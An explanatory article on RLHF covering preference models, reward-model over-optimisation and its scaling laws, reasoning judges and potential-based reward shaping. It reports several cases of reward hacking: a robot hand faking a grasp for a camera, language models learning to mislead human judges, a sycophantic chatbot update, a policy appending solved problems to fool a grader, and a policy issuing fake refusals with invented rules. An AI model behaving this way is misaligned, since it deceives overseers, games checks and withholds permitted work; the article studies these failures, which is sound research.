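# Reward-model over-optimisation and history-dependent models of human preference

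## How a policy is trained on a learned reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a way to train an AI system when nobody can write a formula for what it should do. People compare examples of the system's behaviour, a neural network learns to predict their choices, and the system then trains to earn high scores from that network. Developers have used the method on simulated robots, game-playing programs and, most prominently, the language models behind chatbots. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the method to two research groups that independently proposed learning from preferences in 2011. Its best-known weakness is that a system's score can keep rising while its behaviour gets worse.

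### States, actions and rewards

The vocabulary comes from ordinary reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error. At each step, the system is in some state and takes an action, which helps determine the next state. In *Training Overview*, a chapter of his online textbook on RLHF, Lambert uses the example of a thermostat, where the state is the room's temperature and the action is switching the heater on or off. A trajectory is a sequence of states and actions, and a segment is a short part of a trajectory. The policy is the rule that picks the actions. For a thermostat, it can be as simple as "heat whenever the room is below 70°F", but in modern systems it is usually a neural network that assigns a probability to each possible action.

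A reward is a number assigned to a state and an action, and the return is the sum of the rewards along a trajectory. Many set-ups also apply a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks rewards more the later they come. Training adjusts the policy to increase its average return.

All of this assumes that someone has supplied the reward. Specifying one is easy for a thermostat but hard for a robot that should scramble an egg, an example from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). Designers who write a simple formula for egg-scrambling will often get behaviour that fits the formula but isn't what they wanted. Asking a person to score every step is impractical, because these systems need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. Christiano and colleagues, at OpenAI and DeepMind, had people judge less than 1% of the system's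 behaviour and used a second network, the reward model, to score the rest.

The pipeline runs three processes in parallel. In the first, the policy acts, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm updates it to increase the reward that the reward model predicts. In the second, the software picks pairs of segments from the resulting trajectories and shows them to a person as video clips one or two seconds long. The person says which clip is better, calls them equal, or declines to compare them, in which case the software drops the pair from the data. The third process refits the reward model to all the comparisons so far, and the policy then trains on the new scores.

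The human feedback takes little time. Contractors answered the average query in three to five seconds, and a whole task took them between half an hour and five hours. The researchers asked for comparisons because people gave those more consistently than absolute scores. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour to give. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the post announcing the work, the team also spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand and got a less elegant flip.

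### From comparisons to numbers

A comparison says only which of two segments somebody liked better. To turn many such answers into a reward for each moment, one needs a preference model, meaning an assumption about how the answers arise. The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 for paired comparisons of any kind. Write R(A) for the partial return of segment A, which is the sum of the predicted rewards along it. Then

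P(A preferred to B) = exp R(A) / (exp R(A) + exp R(B))

Suppose the rewards in segment A add up to 2 and those in B add up to 1. The formula gives e² / (e² + e¹), or about 7.39 / 10.11, so there is a 73% chance that the person prefers A. Equal sums give 50%, and the probability approaches 100% as A's lead grows. Chess uses the difference between two players' Elo ratings in the same way to estimate who will win.

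Only the difference between the two sums matters, so sums of 102 and 101 also give 73%. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that comparisons therefore cannot determine the absolute level of a reward. A score of 5 from a reward model is meaningful only relative to the scores of other behaviour. For this reason, Christiano and colleagues rescaled their learned rewards to an average of zero.

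Fitting the reward model means choosing the network's weights so that the formula gives high probability to the choices people actually made. The measure of misfit is the cross-entropy loss:

loss = − Σ [ μ(A) log P(A preferred to B) + μ(B) log P(B preferred to A) ]

The sum runs over all the comparisons. If the person chose A, then μ(A) is 1 and μ(B) is 0; for a tie, both are one half. In the example above, picking A adds 0.31 to the loss and picking B adds 1.31, so a surprising answer changes the weights more than an expected one. Under the plain formula, the chance that a person picks the option with the lower sum shrinks towards zero as the gap between the sums grows. But people make careless mistakes at a fairly steady rate, so Christiano and colleagues assumed that 10% of answers were random.

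The sum in the formula relies on two assumptions about how people judge, which Kim, Park and colleagues (2023) describe in *Preference Transformer*. The first is that people judge each moment on its own. The reward is Markovian, meaning that it depends only on the current state and action. If the state does not record who closed a door, a robot that opens a door it has just shut gets the same reward for opening it as a robot that found the door shut. The second assumption is that all moments count equally. A segment with rewards 0, 0, 2 has the same sum as one with rewards 2, 0, 0, so the formula predicts that viewers are equally likely to prefer either one, even if they care much more about how a clip ends.

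Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that they were simplifying, and noted that a recurrent network, which carries information from step to step, could let the reward depend on everything seen so far. Their reward model for Atari games already took in the last four frames. They also noted that summing rewards without discounting means treating people as indifferent to when things happen.

Kim and colleagues think both assumptions are likely to fail. People watch a clip from beginning to end, so what they see early can affect how they rate what comes later, and psychologists have found that striking moments strongly influence how people judge an experience. These are good reasons to doubt the assumptions, but they do not show that comparisons of two-second clips go wrong in practice. Kim and colleagues replaced the plain sum with a weighted sum of history-dependent rewards, usually called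 non-Markovian rewards in papers. In *The Nature of Preferences*, Lambert describes a different effect of history. Labellers' preferences can shift as they work through many examples in a row, but training treats every answer as independent. A better model of how people judge a single segment would not correct for this shift.

### The same pipeline for language models

For a chatbot, the state is the user's prompt, the action is the entire response, and the reward model gives the whole response one score. As Lambert explains, there is usually no next state, because the response does not determine the next prompt in the training set. The sum in the Bradley-Terry formula then has a single term. Neither assumption causes problems within one response, since the reward model scores the full text. They can matter again when someone has to combine scores for separate steps, as in a conversation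 with several turns or a long task carried out by an AI agent.

Language models also start from a policy that is already good, and developers do not want to lose what it can do. They therefore maximise

average reward − β × KL divergence from the starting policy

where the KL divergence measures how far the policy's distribution of outputs has moved, and β sets how much each unit of movement costs. Liu and colleagues give the reason for the penalty: without it the policy may drift far from its starting point and exploit weaknesses in the reward model. By 2026 preference training is one stage among several. The published recipe for the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, for instance, does most of its reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, and brings in preference reward models near the end.

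### Over-optimisation and where it comes from

The learned reward model's score is a proxy reward, a stand-in for what people want. Over-optimisation is further training that raises the proxy reward while the gold reward, the score that an experimenter takes as the truth, stalls or falls. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), which provided the standard measurements of the effect, treats it as a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The definition has changed little since then, and *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) also describes performance that can "plateau or degrade" beyond a certain amount of optimisation. Over-optimisation is easily confused with overfitting, in which a network does well on its training examples and badly on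 new examples of the same task. Lambert explains in *Lecture 9* of his course on RLHF that an over-optimised policy does improve at the proxy, even on new prompts, but the proxy measures the wrong thing.

A proxy reward can be wrong because the reward model differs from the human judgments it was fitted to (model error), or because those judgments differ from what the person wants on reflection (judgment error).

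In 2017, Christiano and colleagues tested a reward model fitted only to comparisons from the start of training, with none added as the policy changed. On the video game Pong, the resulting policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which produced extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence of events. The comparisons in these tests came almost entirely from the game's true score, so the error was probably in the reward model rather than in human judgment. The reward model had captured only part of the goal, and the policy learned to do only that part. Collecting comparisons throughout training fixed the problem.

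The standard early example of judgment error comes from the same project. Human evaluators watched through a camera as a robot tried to grasp an object. The policy learned to hold the robot's hand in front of the object, which looked like a successful grasp from the camera's angle even though the hand had not gripped anything. OpenAI described this as a policy that tricks the evaluators. The reward model may have predicted human approval accurately, but the evaluators were mistaken in giving it. More comparisons from the same people using the same camera would have reinforced the error. The team instead added thick white lines to the scene so that the evaluators could judge depth.

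Later cases are harder to dismiss than that toy example, which a few lines fixed. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained language models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, then gave people three minutes to judge each answer and ten to judge each program. They distinguished between whether the output was correct, whether people approved of it, and the reward used in training. After training, approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points depending on the set-up, while correctness barely changed. In one question-answering set-up, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41% to 65%. The time limits surely made the judges easier to fool, but many paid labellers work under conditions that have the same effect.

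Something similar reached the public in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that agreed with nearly anything users said. OpenAI withdrew it three days later. According to Lambert, the training had included a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and this reward outweighed the others. Users who tried the update in comparison tests had preferred it.

The distinction limits what a better preference model can achieve. A formula that allows for history may follow people's choices more closely, and so reduce model error, but it will also follow their mistakes more closely. Experiments like those of Gao and colleagues, in which a gold reward model both supplies the comparisons and grades the result, exclude judgment error by design, so they test a remedy only against model error.

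### What the trainer has to decide

Anyone who trains on a learned reward, or checks the work of someone who did, needs some kind of gold reward to compare the proxy with; otherwise the training curve will look healthy to the end. They also need to distinguish the part of the learned reward that specifies the behaviour from the part that only speeds up learning, which are easy to confuse. On the simulated robot tasks of Christiano and colleagues, a reward learned from 1,400 comparisons generated from the true reward trained slightly better policies than the true reward itself. The learned reward could not have been more accurate than the true one, and they guessed that it gave more helpful signals during learning. A history-dependent model that produces better policies might also do so because its signals are more helpful, in which case it would offer no particular protection against over-optimisation.

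Before building a history-dependent model of preference, a trainer should find out whether the people making the comparisons take history into account. If they do, the trainer must choose a formula for the model and then test the policies trained on it, because a model that predicts choices well can still produce a bad policy. Developers of chatbots and agents must also choose whether to ask for judgments of single replies or of whole conversations or finished tasks. The reward model will still be partly wrong after these steps, so the trainer must also decide how strongly to let the policy optimise against it.

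## Measuring over-optimisation

People could supply the gold reward used to detect over-optimisation, but their time is expensive, and quality changes so little between successive stages of training that each measurement needs many labels. In 2022 Gao and colleagues replaced the people with a large reward model, which made measurements cheap enough to plot whole curves. Later work has mostly confirmed the shape of those curves, but the specific numbers come from GPT-3 models and are now only of historical interest.

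### The gold-reward method

The experiments used the set-up that OpenAI had built for InstructGPT, an early model trained to follow written instructions. The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a gold model. Gao and colleagues took InstructGPT's own reward model, with 6 billion parameters, and treated its score as the truth.
2. Label comparisons. The policy writes two responses to the same prompt, and the one with the higher gold score always counts as preferred. The team made 100,000 such comparisons and held back a tenth of them for testing.
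3. Fit proxy reward models to the labels. These had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.
4. Optimise a policy against one proxy. The team used either best-of-n, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, or reinforcement learning.
5. Score the resulting responses with both models at many points along the way.

Reward models have no natural zero, so the team shifted each one's scores so that the starting policy averaged zero. They also scaled the gold scores to a variance of one, so a gold score of 1 is one standard deviation above the starting policy's average.

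In one example, a small proxy of 12 million parameters was used to select responses to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 responses was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a sentence about a tornado full of sharp debris, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Scores for single questions are erratic, and the gold score for this one had risen again at the best of 30,000 responses. The clean curves appear only in averages over many prompts.

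The horizontal axis of those curves is the distance the policy has moved from its starting point. Gao and colleagues defined d as the square root of the KL divergence, because the divergence behaves like a squared distance. For best-of-n, the divergence follows from n alone. Rank all possible responses by proxy score, and let u be the fraction of responses that rank below a given one. For a random draw, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1. For the best of n draws, u has density n·u^(n−1), which piles up near 1. The KL divergence is the average of log(n·u^(n−1)) over the selected responses, and since log u averages −1/n there,

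KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Ten draws cost 1.4 nats, a thousand cost 5.9, and 60,000 cost 10.

This formula is only an upper bound, as Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*. Researchers had long treated it as exact, but its derivation assumes that no response is sampled twice. If a policy has two equally likely outputs, one better than the other, best-of-n soon picks the better one almost every time as n grows. The true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula's value keeps growing with n. If no response has a probability above δ, the error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ. For paragraph-length responses, δ is usually tiny and the formula is close, but it can be badly wrong for one-word or multiple-choice answers. Beirami and colleagues propose an alternative estimator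 that uses the probability of the selected response.

### Two laws and where they peak

Gao and colleagues found that two simple formulas fitted the gold scores:

best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

Some later surveys misstate the reinforcement-learning law. In the original, the logarithm is of d itself, and d multiplies the whole bracket. In both laws, α governs the early gains and β how quickly they turn into losses. Both coefficients must be estimated from measurements, and they differ between the two methods and between reward models.

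For best-of-n, the slope of the gold score is α − 2βd. It is zero at d = α/(2β), where the score peaks at α²/(4β). (A caption in the paper gives α/(2β) as the maximum score, but that is the distance at which the maximum occurs.) With the illustrative values α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gold score peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5, a divergence of 6.25 nats or about 1,400 draws. The score drops to 0.8 by d = 4, and at d = 5 the policy is no better than it was at the start.

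For reinforcement learning, the slope of the gold score is α − β log d − β, so the score peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), where it equals βd. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, the peak is at d = e^1.5, or about 4.48, where the gold score is about 1.79 and the divergence is about 20 nats.

A trainer can estimate the coefficients well before the peak. Dividing the best-of-n gold score by d gives α − βd, a straight line. Suppose the gold score is 0.8 at d = 1 (about 6 draws) and 1.2 at d = 2 (about 147 draws). The ratios are 0.8 and 0.6, so β is 0.2 and α is 1, and the law predicts a peak near 1,400 draws. The same method works for reinforcement learning with log d on the horizontal axis, but the predicted peak is more sensitive to errors in the coefficients because the ratio α/β sits in an exponent. Reducing β by 10%, from 0.4 to 0.36, would move the reinforcement-learning peak from 20 nats to 35. The same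 percentage reduction would move the best-of-n peak only from d = 2.5 to 2.78.

The evidence for extrapolating the best-of-n law is stronger than for the reinforcement-learning law. Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n law using data up to n = 1,000, then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000 and found that the law still predicted the gold scores well. They also extrapolated the reinforcement-learning law from small distances to larger ones, but they had already seen the results at larger distances when they chose the formula. That law also fails very close to the starting point, where it implies an infinite slope. The alternatives they tried with a finite slope either extrapolated worse or needed an extra parameter.

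*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* found no satisfactory formula for the proxy score. This is inconvenient because most training runs record only the proxy score.

### What moved the peak in 2022

Larger proxy reward models gave higher gold scores. With the policy fixed at 1.2 billion parameters and the data at 90,000 comparisons, the coefficients changed smoothly and roughly logarithmically with the proxy's parameter count. For reinforcement learning, α hardly changed, so nearly all the benefit of a larger proxy came from a smaller β, which made the gold score decline later and more gently.

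More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. Below that, reward models of every size did little better than guessing. Repeating the same comparisons helped much less than adding new ones. Guessing gives a loss of 0.693. One pass over 2,000 comparisons reduced the loss to 0.686, four passes over the same 2,000 reduced it to 0.684, and one pass over 8,000 different comparisons reduced it to 0.655. Above the threshold, all the models improved with more data, and the larger ones generally improved faster, but the coefficients did not follow a clean law in the amount of data. Gao and colleagues also suspected that two reward models with the same loss on held-out comparisons would be equally robust to optimisation, regardless of their size and the amount of training data. They found only weak evidence for this, and the 2026 experiments described below count against using held-out accuracy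 to predict robustness.

Over-optimisation differed little between the two policy sizes tested. The policy with 6 billion parameters started from a higher gold score than the one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimisation. But both reached their highest gold score at nearly the same divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

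Best-of-n and reinforcement learning diverge from the starting policy at very different rates. Best-of-n searches close to the starting policy, and its divergence grows with the logarithm of n. In reinforcement learning each update builds on the last, and without a penalty the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. Lambert estimates the difference on the published plots at about tenfold. A divergence of 10 nats is therefore large for best-of-n but small for reinforcement learning, and a safe limit found with one method does not apply to the other. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold scores against proxy scores instead, the two methods looked much more alike, though reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak. They ran nearly all of these experiments without a KL penalty. In their tests, adding the penalty had much the same effect as stopping early.

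### Why the gold score falls

Any reward model makes random errors, so picking the highest score partly selects for errors that raise the score. But noise of the kind Gao and colleagues modelled cannot explain the whole effect, because it cannot produce a peak.

Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus an independent random error, that both follow a bell curve, and that both average zero. Among responses with a given proxy score,

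expected gold score = proxy score × Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(error))

If the two variances are equal, a response with a proxy score of 4 has an expected gold score of 2, and a response with a proxy score of 6 has an expected gold score of 3. The proxy's overestimate grows from 2 to 3, but the expected gold score still rises. It always rises with the proxy score because the fraction in the formula is always positive. Gao and colleagues proved that the same formula holds approximately when the error stays within a narrow range instead of following a bell curve.

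Selecting responses for higher reward can fail to improve quality if extreme errors in the reward are common enough. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) distinguishes light-tailed errors, whose probability drops at least exponentially as they get larger, from heavy-tailed errors, whose probability drops more slowly than any exponential. Suppose one response in 10,000 receives a mistaken bonus, different each time and far larger than any real difference in quality. The best of 10 draws will almost never include such a response, so selection works as intended. The best of 100,000 will almost certainly include several, and the one with the biggest bonus will win, so its quality will be that of a random response. The paper proves that if the error is independent of quality and heavy-tailed enough, raising the score a response must reach eventually brings average quality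 back to where it started. If the error's tails are light enough, quality keeps rising for as long as there are better responses to find.

Heavy-tailed noise could explain a rise and fall, but two things count against it as the main cause. Kwa and colleagues scored tens of thousands of sampled token sequences with two open reward models, and the scores looked mostly light-tailed. Also, independent noise, however heavy-tailed, cannot push the average below its starting level, because a better response always has at least as good a chance of selection as a worse one, yet the fitted laws fall below their starting level of zero and keep falling.

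The remaining errors depend on what the policy produces. A reward model learns from a certain range of responses, and optimisation moves the policy out of that range. Gao and colleagues give an example involving length, which they had seen in other experiments. If longer answers were better throughout the training data, the reward model may have learned that longer is always better, and the policy will then write answers far longer than anyone wants. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes a case from best-of-n in which a long answer full of mathematical steps scored higher than 99.8% of all the responses, although it was wrong and ignored the required format. Larger values of n make this worse because more draws include more such elaborate answers.

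These explanations correspond to categories in a taxonomy of Goodhart's law that David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant published in 2018. Selection on noise is "regressional" Goodhart, and failure outside the training data is "extremal". In the "causal" kind, the reward model relies on a feature that accompanies quality without producing it. For example, informative answers tend to be long, but padding an answer does not make it more informative. Gao and colleagues expected the causal kind to affect their curves in much the same way as noise. In the "adversarial" kind, the policy actively manipulates the proxy. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to do this, and warned that the laws might break down once models were strong enough.

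"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" attributes the gap between α and the steeper climb of the proxy score to noise, and most of β to the reward model's failure outside its training data. This reading of the fitted curve is plausible, but the experiments did not measure the two kinds of error separately.

Gao and colleagues describe extremal failure as occurring when a proxy does not depend on features it should depend on. A Markovian reward model fitted to the preferences of people who care about what happened earlier has this defect, and more comparisons would not remove it. A history-dependent model might therefore lower β, although nobody has yet published over-optimisation curves for one.

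### What a synthetic judge leaves out

Gao and colleagues say the main limitation of their work is that the gold-reward method leaves out judgment error. The riddle shows how wrong a gold score can be, even on an easy question. The response that the proxy scored highest, out of 30,000, was that a pothole lets water penetrate its cavity. The gold model gave this response 0.55, a higher score than it gave the sponge answer.

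The synthetic set-up is also simpler than real training because its labels are consistent, whereas people often contradict each other and themselves. Gao and colleagues also worried that reward models resemble one another. If the gold model and the proxy share a flaw, a policy can exploit it without lowering the gold score.

In his lecture on over-optimisation, Lambert describes an Anthropic experiment that used human comparisons instead of synthetic labels. The researchers split the comparisons in half, trained a 52-billion-parameter reward model on each half, optimised the policy against one model and scored it with both. The method only requires setting aside half the data, so any team that has collected comparisons can use it. It detects errors peculiar to one half but misses those that both models share, including every mistake that the labellers made consistently.

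Where a task has known answers, comparing the policy's answers with them is a better check and needs no gold model. *ScalePRM* (2025) reports training runs on such problems in which the reward came from a generative reward model, a language model that writes out its assessment. Unless the format was tightly constrained, the policy learned to append an unrelated, previously solved problem to its answer. The reward model then graded the appended problem and gave full marks. Training reward reached its maximum while accuracy on the test problems fell to nearly zero. Essays, advice and conversation have no answer key, and the nearest equivalent is the judgement of a person with more time and information than the original labellers had.

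### Replications and corrections

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) surveys later studies that found the same rise and fall beyond the reward models of 2022. The pattern appeared in direct preference optimisation, which trains the policy on comparisons without fitting a separate reward model, and in several methods that select among finished outputs. With direct preference optimisation, quality could start to decline before training had gone through the data once. Kwa and colleagues proved that some flawed scores can be optimised indefinitely without harm, so the survey's description of the eventual drop in quality as a "structural guarantee" of optimising a flawed score is too strong. The studies support a weaker claim, that real reward models seldom have such harmless flaws.

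Aouad and colleagues supplied the missing law for the amount of data in September 2026. They repeated the gold-reward design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They drew 8,192 responses to each of 128 test prompts and recorded the highest gold score that each proxy could reach. This peak grew with the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, that formula explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for the square root of M. Log M explained 99.0%, so the safe conclusion is that returns diminish roughly logarithmically. The pattern held when the team added enough noise to flip a third of the labels.

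Their theory explains why. The gain over the starting policy can never exceed

σ √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the spread of gold scores, K is the KL divergence the policy may use, and p is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The first term in the braces limits what optimisation can achieve with perfect information, and the second limits what M comparisons can reveal about which responses are good. Once K exceeds the second term, further optimisation has nothing reliable left to work with. K should therefore grow with log(pM), so ten times as much data justifies only about 2.3 more nats. Since nobody knows p for a real task, the rule tells a trainer how to adjust a limit that already works when the dataset grows. It does not supply the limit.

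Aouad and colleagues tested selection and reweighting of responses from a fixed policy. They did not run reinforcement learning, and their labels came from a model. Their curve rises steadily from 600 comparisons, which suggests that the threshold near 2,000 was specific to the older models.

### Judges that reason before scoring

Many developers now use language models as judges, and some write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. These reasoning judges do better on standard tests of judging. Two studies from 2026 tested whether they also train better policies, and the results seem at first to conflict.

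In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI that reasons before answering, as the gold judge. They trained smaller judges on its scores from 0 to 9, then trained three different policies against those judges. When the judges did not reason, most policies followed the familiar curve, ending with the top score of 9 from their training judge while their gold scores rose and then fell. Larger judges, up to 14 billion parameters, delayed the fall and raised the peak, but none prevented the fall.

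With reasoning judges, the gold score kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then sharply. This rise hid over-optimisation, which the researchers found by reading the outputs. When asked for 350 words on habits that lead to success, one policy produced a refusal stating that platform policy forbade writing text. The refusal was followed by an end-of-response marker, a passage praising the refusal as correct, and an invented rule banning what the user had asked for. The researchers found the same strategy throughout the more than 100 outputs they inspected. It still worked after they rewrote the gold judge's instructions to warn against it. It also worked on GPT-4.1, the judge for the public benchmark Arena-Hard, where this 8-billion-parameter policy beat a much stronger baseline about 90% of the time in creative writing.

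This is the adversarial case that Gao and colleagues thought their own models were too weak to produce. The gold score stayed high because the policy had found outputs that exploited both the proxy and the gold judge. A gold score that never falls is therefore not enough to show that a policy is good, and anyone running this kind of test should also read a sample of outputs from the end of training.

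Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, got the opposite ranking on creative writing. Their gold judge was a 32-billion-parameter model that was trained on Reddit votes on stories and gave its verdicts without reasoning. Among smaller judges, those that reasoned agreed with the gold judge more often on a fixed set of stories than those that answered directly. But the policy trained by the direct judge reached a higher peak in seven of eight matched settings. Its average advantage across all eight was 126 Elo points, and the uncertainty interval excluded zero in five. The policies trained by reasoning judges also lost more after their peak, 130 points on average against 60.

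Even within one training run, a reasoning judge saved after 250 steps trained a better policy than its successor at 300 steps, although the earlier judge agreed with the gold judge on 79.2% of the fixed comparisons and the later one on 82.3%. A trainer who picks a reward model by held-out accuracy alone may therefore pick the wrong one. The 2022 finding about policy size did not hold here either. With a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, an 8-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 130 and a 4-billion-parameter policy around step 320, while smaller policies were still near their best when the recording ended.

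The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because their reasoning judges were trained differently. The successful reasoning judges of Liu and colleagues first learned to copy the gold judge's written reasoning. When the team skipped that stage and trained reasoning judges only on whether their scores were right, the usual rise and fall returned, even though one such judge agreed with the gold judge almost as well as its counterpart that had copied the reasoning (85.1 against 85.9, where 100 is perfect agreement). The reasoning judges of Raychev and colleagues also learned from verdicts alone. In both studies, the proxy that did best was the one that worked most like the gold judge, reasoning if the gold judge reasoned and answering directly if it did not. Part of each result may therefore measure resemblance to the gold judge rather than quality, a possibility Raychev and colleagues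 raise themselves. When they had a different, larger judge compare 80 pairs of stories, it preferred those from the directly trained policies in only 42.

A high gold score also did not guarantee good writing. When the policy and the direct judge had 4 billion parameters each, 94% of the stories sampled at the peak gold score opened with the same line. The gold judge only compared pairs of stories written for the same prompt, so repetition across prompts could not lower the score.

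## Separating what the reward specifies from what speeds up learning

To tell whether a new reward describes the wanted behaviour better or only gives more helpful signals, a trainer can compare the policies with the highest possible average return under the old and new rewards. The change alters the specification if these best policies differ, and is reward shaping if they stay the same and only the speed at which training finds one changes.

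Many papers use "shaping" more loosely. *Iterative Reward Shaping using Human Feedback for Correcting Reward Misspecification* (Gajcin, McCarthy and colleagues, 2023) starts from a misspecified reward. The agent gains 1 for reaching a goal and loses 1 for each step forward, but loses nothing for turning on the spot, so it turns forever. A simulated user marks runs of four turns in a row, a network learns to predict the marks, and its output becomes a penalty. The penalty is meant to change which behaviour is best, so by the definition above it belongs to the specification. Other researchers use "shaping" to mean squashing a reward model's scores into a bounded range to limit exploitation.

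### Bonuses that pay for going in circles

A robot on a square grid earns 10 for reaching a goal and nothing otherwise, with no discounting. It may wander for a long time before it earns anything, so its designer adds a bonus of 1 for every step that brings it closer to the goal, with no penalty for steps away. If the goal lies up and to the right, the robot can circle a single square of the grid forever by moving right, up, left and down. Two of those four steps bring it closer, so each lap earns 2. From four steps away, walking straight to the goal earns 14 in total, while eight laps earn 16. A bigger reward at the goal only increases the number of laps needed to earn more than walking straight there.

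Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm encountered this problem in 1998 when they trained a simulated bicycle to ride to a goal. They rewarded it for driving towards the goal and did not punish it for driving away. They reported that the bicycle rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres (quoted in Klassen, 2016, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, seminar slides).

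The paper that the slides explain contains the standard remedy. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, give every state s a number Φ(s), its potential. For a move from state s to state s′, they add

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward, where γ is the discount factor. Their theorem is that this leaves the set of best policies unchanged, whatever the potential. For the robot, let the potential be minus the number of steps to the goal, with γ = 1. A step closer now pays 1 and a step away costs 1, so the lap pays 1 + 1 − 1 − 1 = 0.

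### Why the terms cancel

Write s₀, s₁, …, s_T for the states along a trajectory. With discounting, the shaping rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γ^(T−1)[γΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_(T−1))] = γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The potentials between the two ends cancel, leaving one term for the first state and one for the last. The first, −Φ(s₀), is the same for all policies that start in the same state. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) explains why the last term needs care. If the task never ends, this term shrinks to zero as long as γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded. If the task can end, the usual solution is to set the potential of every terminal state to zero. Otherwise, the shaping may reward the policy for finishing in one terminal state rather than another.

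With discounting, a loop can earn shaping reward, but never more than the alternatives. When the robot is ten steps from the goal, its potential is −10. With γ = 0.9, its first four-step lap earns 10 × (1 − 0.9⁴), or about 3.4, and circling forever earns 10 in total. Walking straight to the goal also earns 10 in shaping reward, plus the goal reward.

The same result holds for single decisions. Let Q\*(s, a) be the return from taking action a in state s and following a best policy afterwards. Shaping lowers Q\*(s, a) by Φ(s) for every action in that state, so the ranking of the actions stays the same. Klassen notes that the identity holds for every policy, so a policy that is nearly best under the shaped reward is also nearly best under the original. This matters because training rarely finds the exact optimum.

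The theorem's converse is that any other extra reward that depends only on the states and action of a single move will change the best policy in some environment. A particular bonus may still be safe in a particular environment. Mirchandani, Karamcheti and Sadigh (2021), in *ELLA*, trained agents to follow instructions such as "put the red ball next to the blue box" and gave them a bonus λ for completing useful smaller tasks, such as going to the ball. To prevent circling, they gave each bonus at most once per episode. When the agent completed the whole instruction at step N, they also subtracted γ^(t−N)λ for each bonus given at step t. After discounting, this removes exactly what the bonus had added, so a successful episode ends with its original return. A failed episode keeps its bonuses, so they must be small enough that failing with all of them still gives a lower return than succeeding.

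How much a potential helps depends on how well it is chosen. Let V\*(s) be the return that a best policy earns from state s. If the designer could set Φ(s) = V\*(s), the best achievable return from every state would become zero, and the agent could choose the best action from the immediate reward alone. Designers don't know V\* before training, so they estimate it. Ng and colleagues did this for a grid in which a move succeeded 80% of the time and otherwise went in a random direction. They divided the distance to the goal by 0.8 to estimate the number of moves still needed, and used the negative of that number as the potential.

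Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (2003) shows that, for methods that keep a table of estimated Q-values, adding the shaping reward has the same effect on learning as starting the table at the potential Φ(s) instead of at zero. The proof does not automatically extend to neural networks.

### Safe shaping of a wrong reward

Potential-based shaping preserves the best policies of any reward it is added to, including a bad one. Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, shows this with a simulated cleaning robot. A sensor counts the cells that do not look dirty. The robot can carry dirt to a bin or hide it under a rug, and the sensor gives both the same score. Osei trained the robot on the sensor's reward plus a potential based on the distance to the nearest dirt or, when the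 robot was carrying some, to the bin. After 500 episodes, the robot reached a sensor score of 23 out of 24 but had delivered no dirt to the bin.

Osei then changed the specification by adding a penalty for covering dirt and for ending an episode with dirt still in hand. The new policy covered no dirt and delivered two of the four pieces, with the same sensor score of 23. The penalty may not explain all of the improvement, because this robot also trained for 300 more episodes and learned from demonstrations of honest cleaning. The experiment used a single layout.

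### Why a learned reward mixes the two roles

Osei could tell the shaping term from the specification term because they were separate lines in a formula. A reward model doesn't separate the two. Bahrpeyma classes the learned rewards of RLHF as reward replacement because the reward model takes the place of a task reward that nobody has written down. The shaping theorem therefore guarantees nothing about the learned reward unless someone can show how it relates to the intended one.

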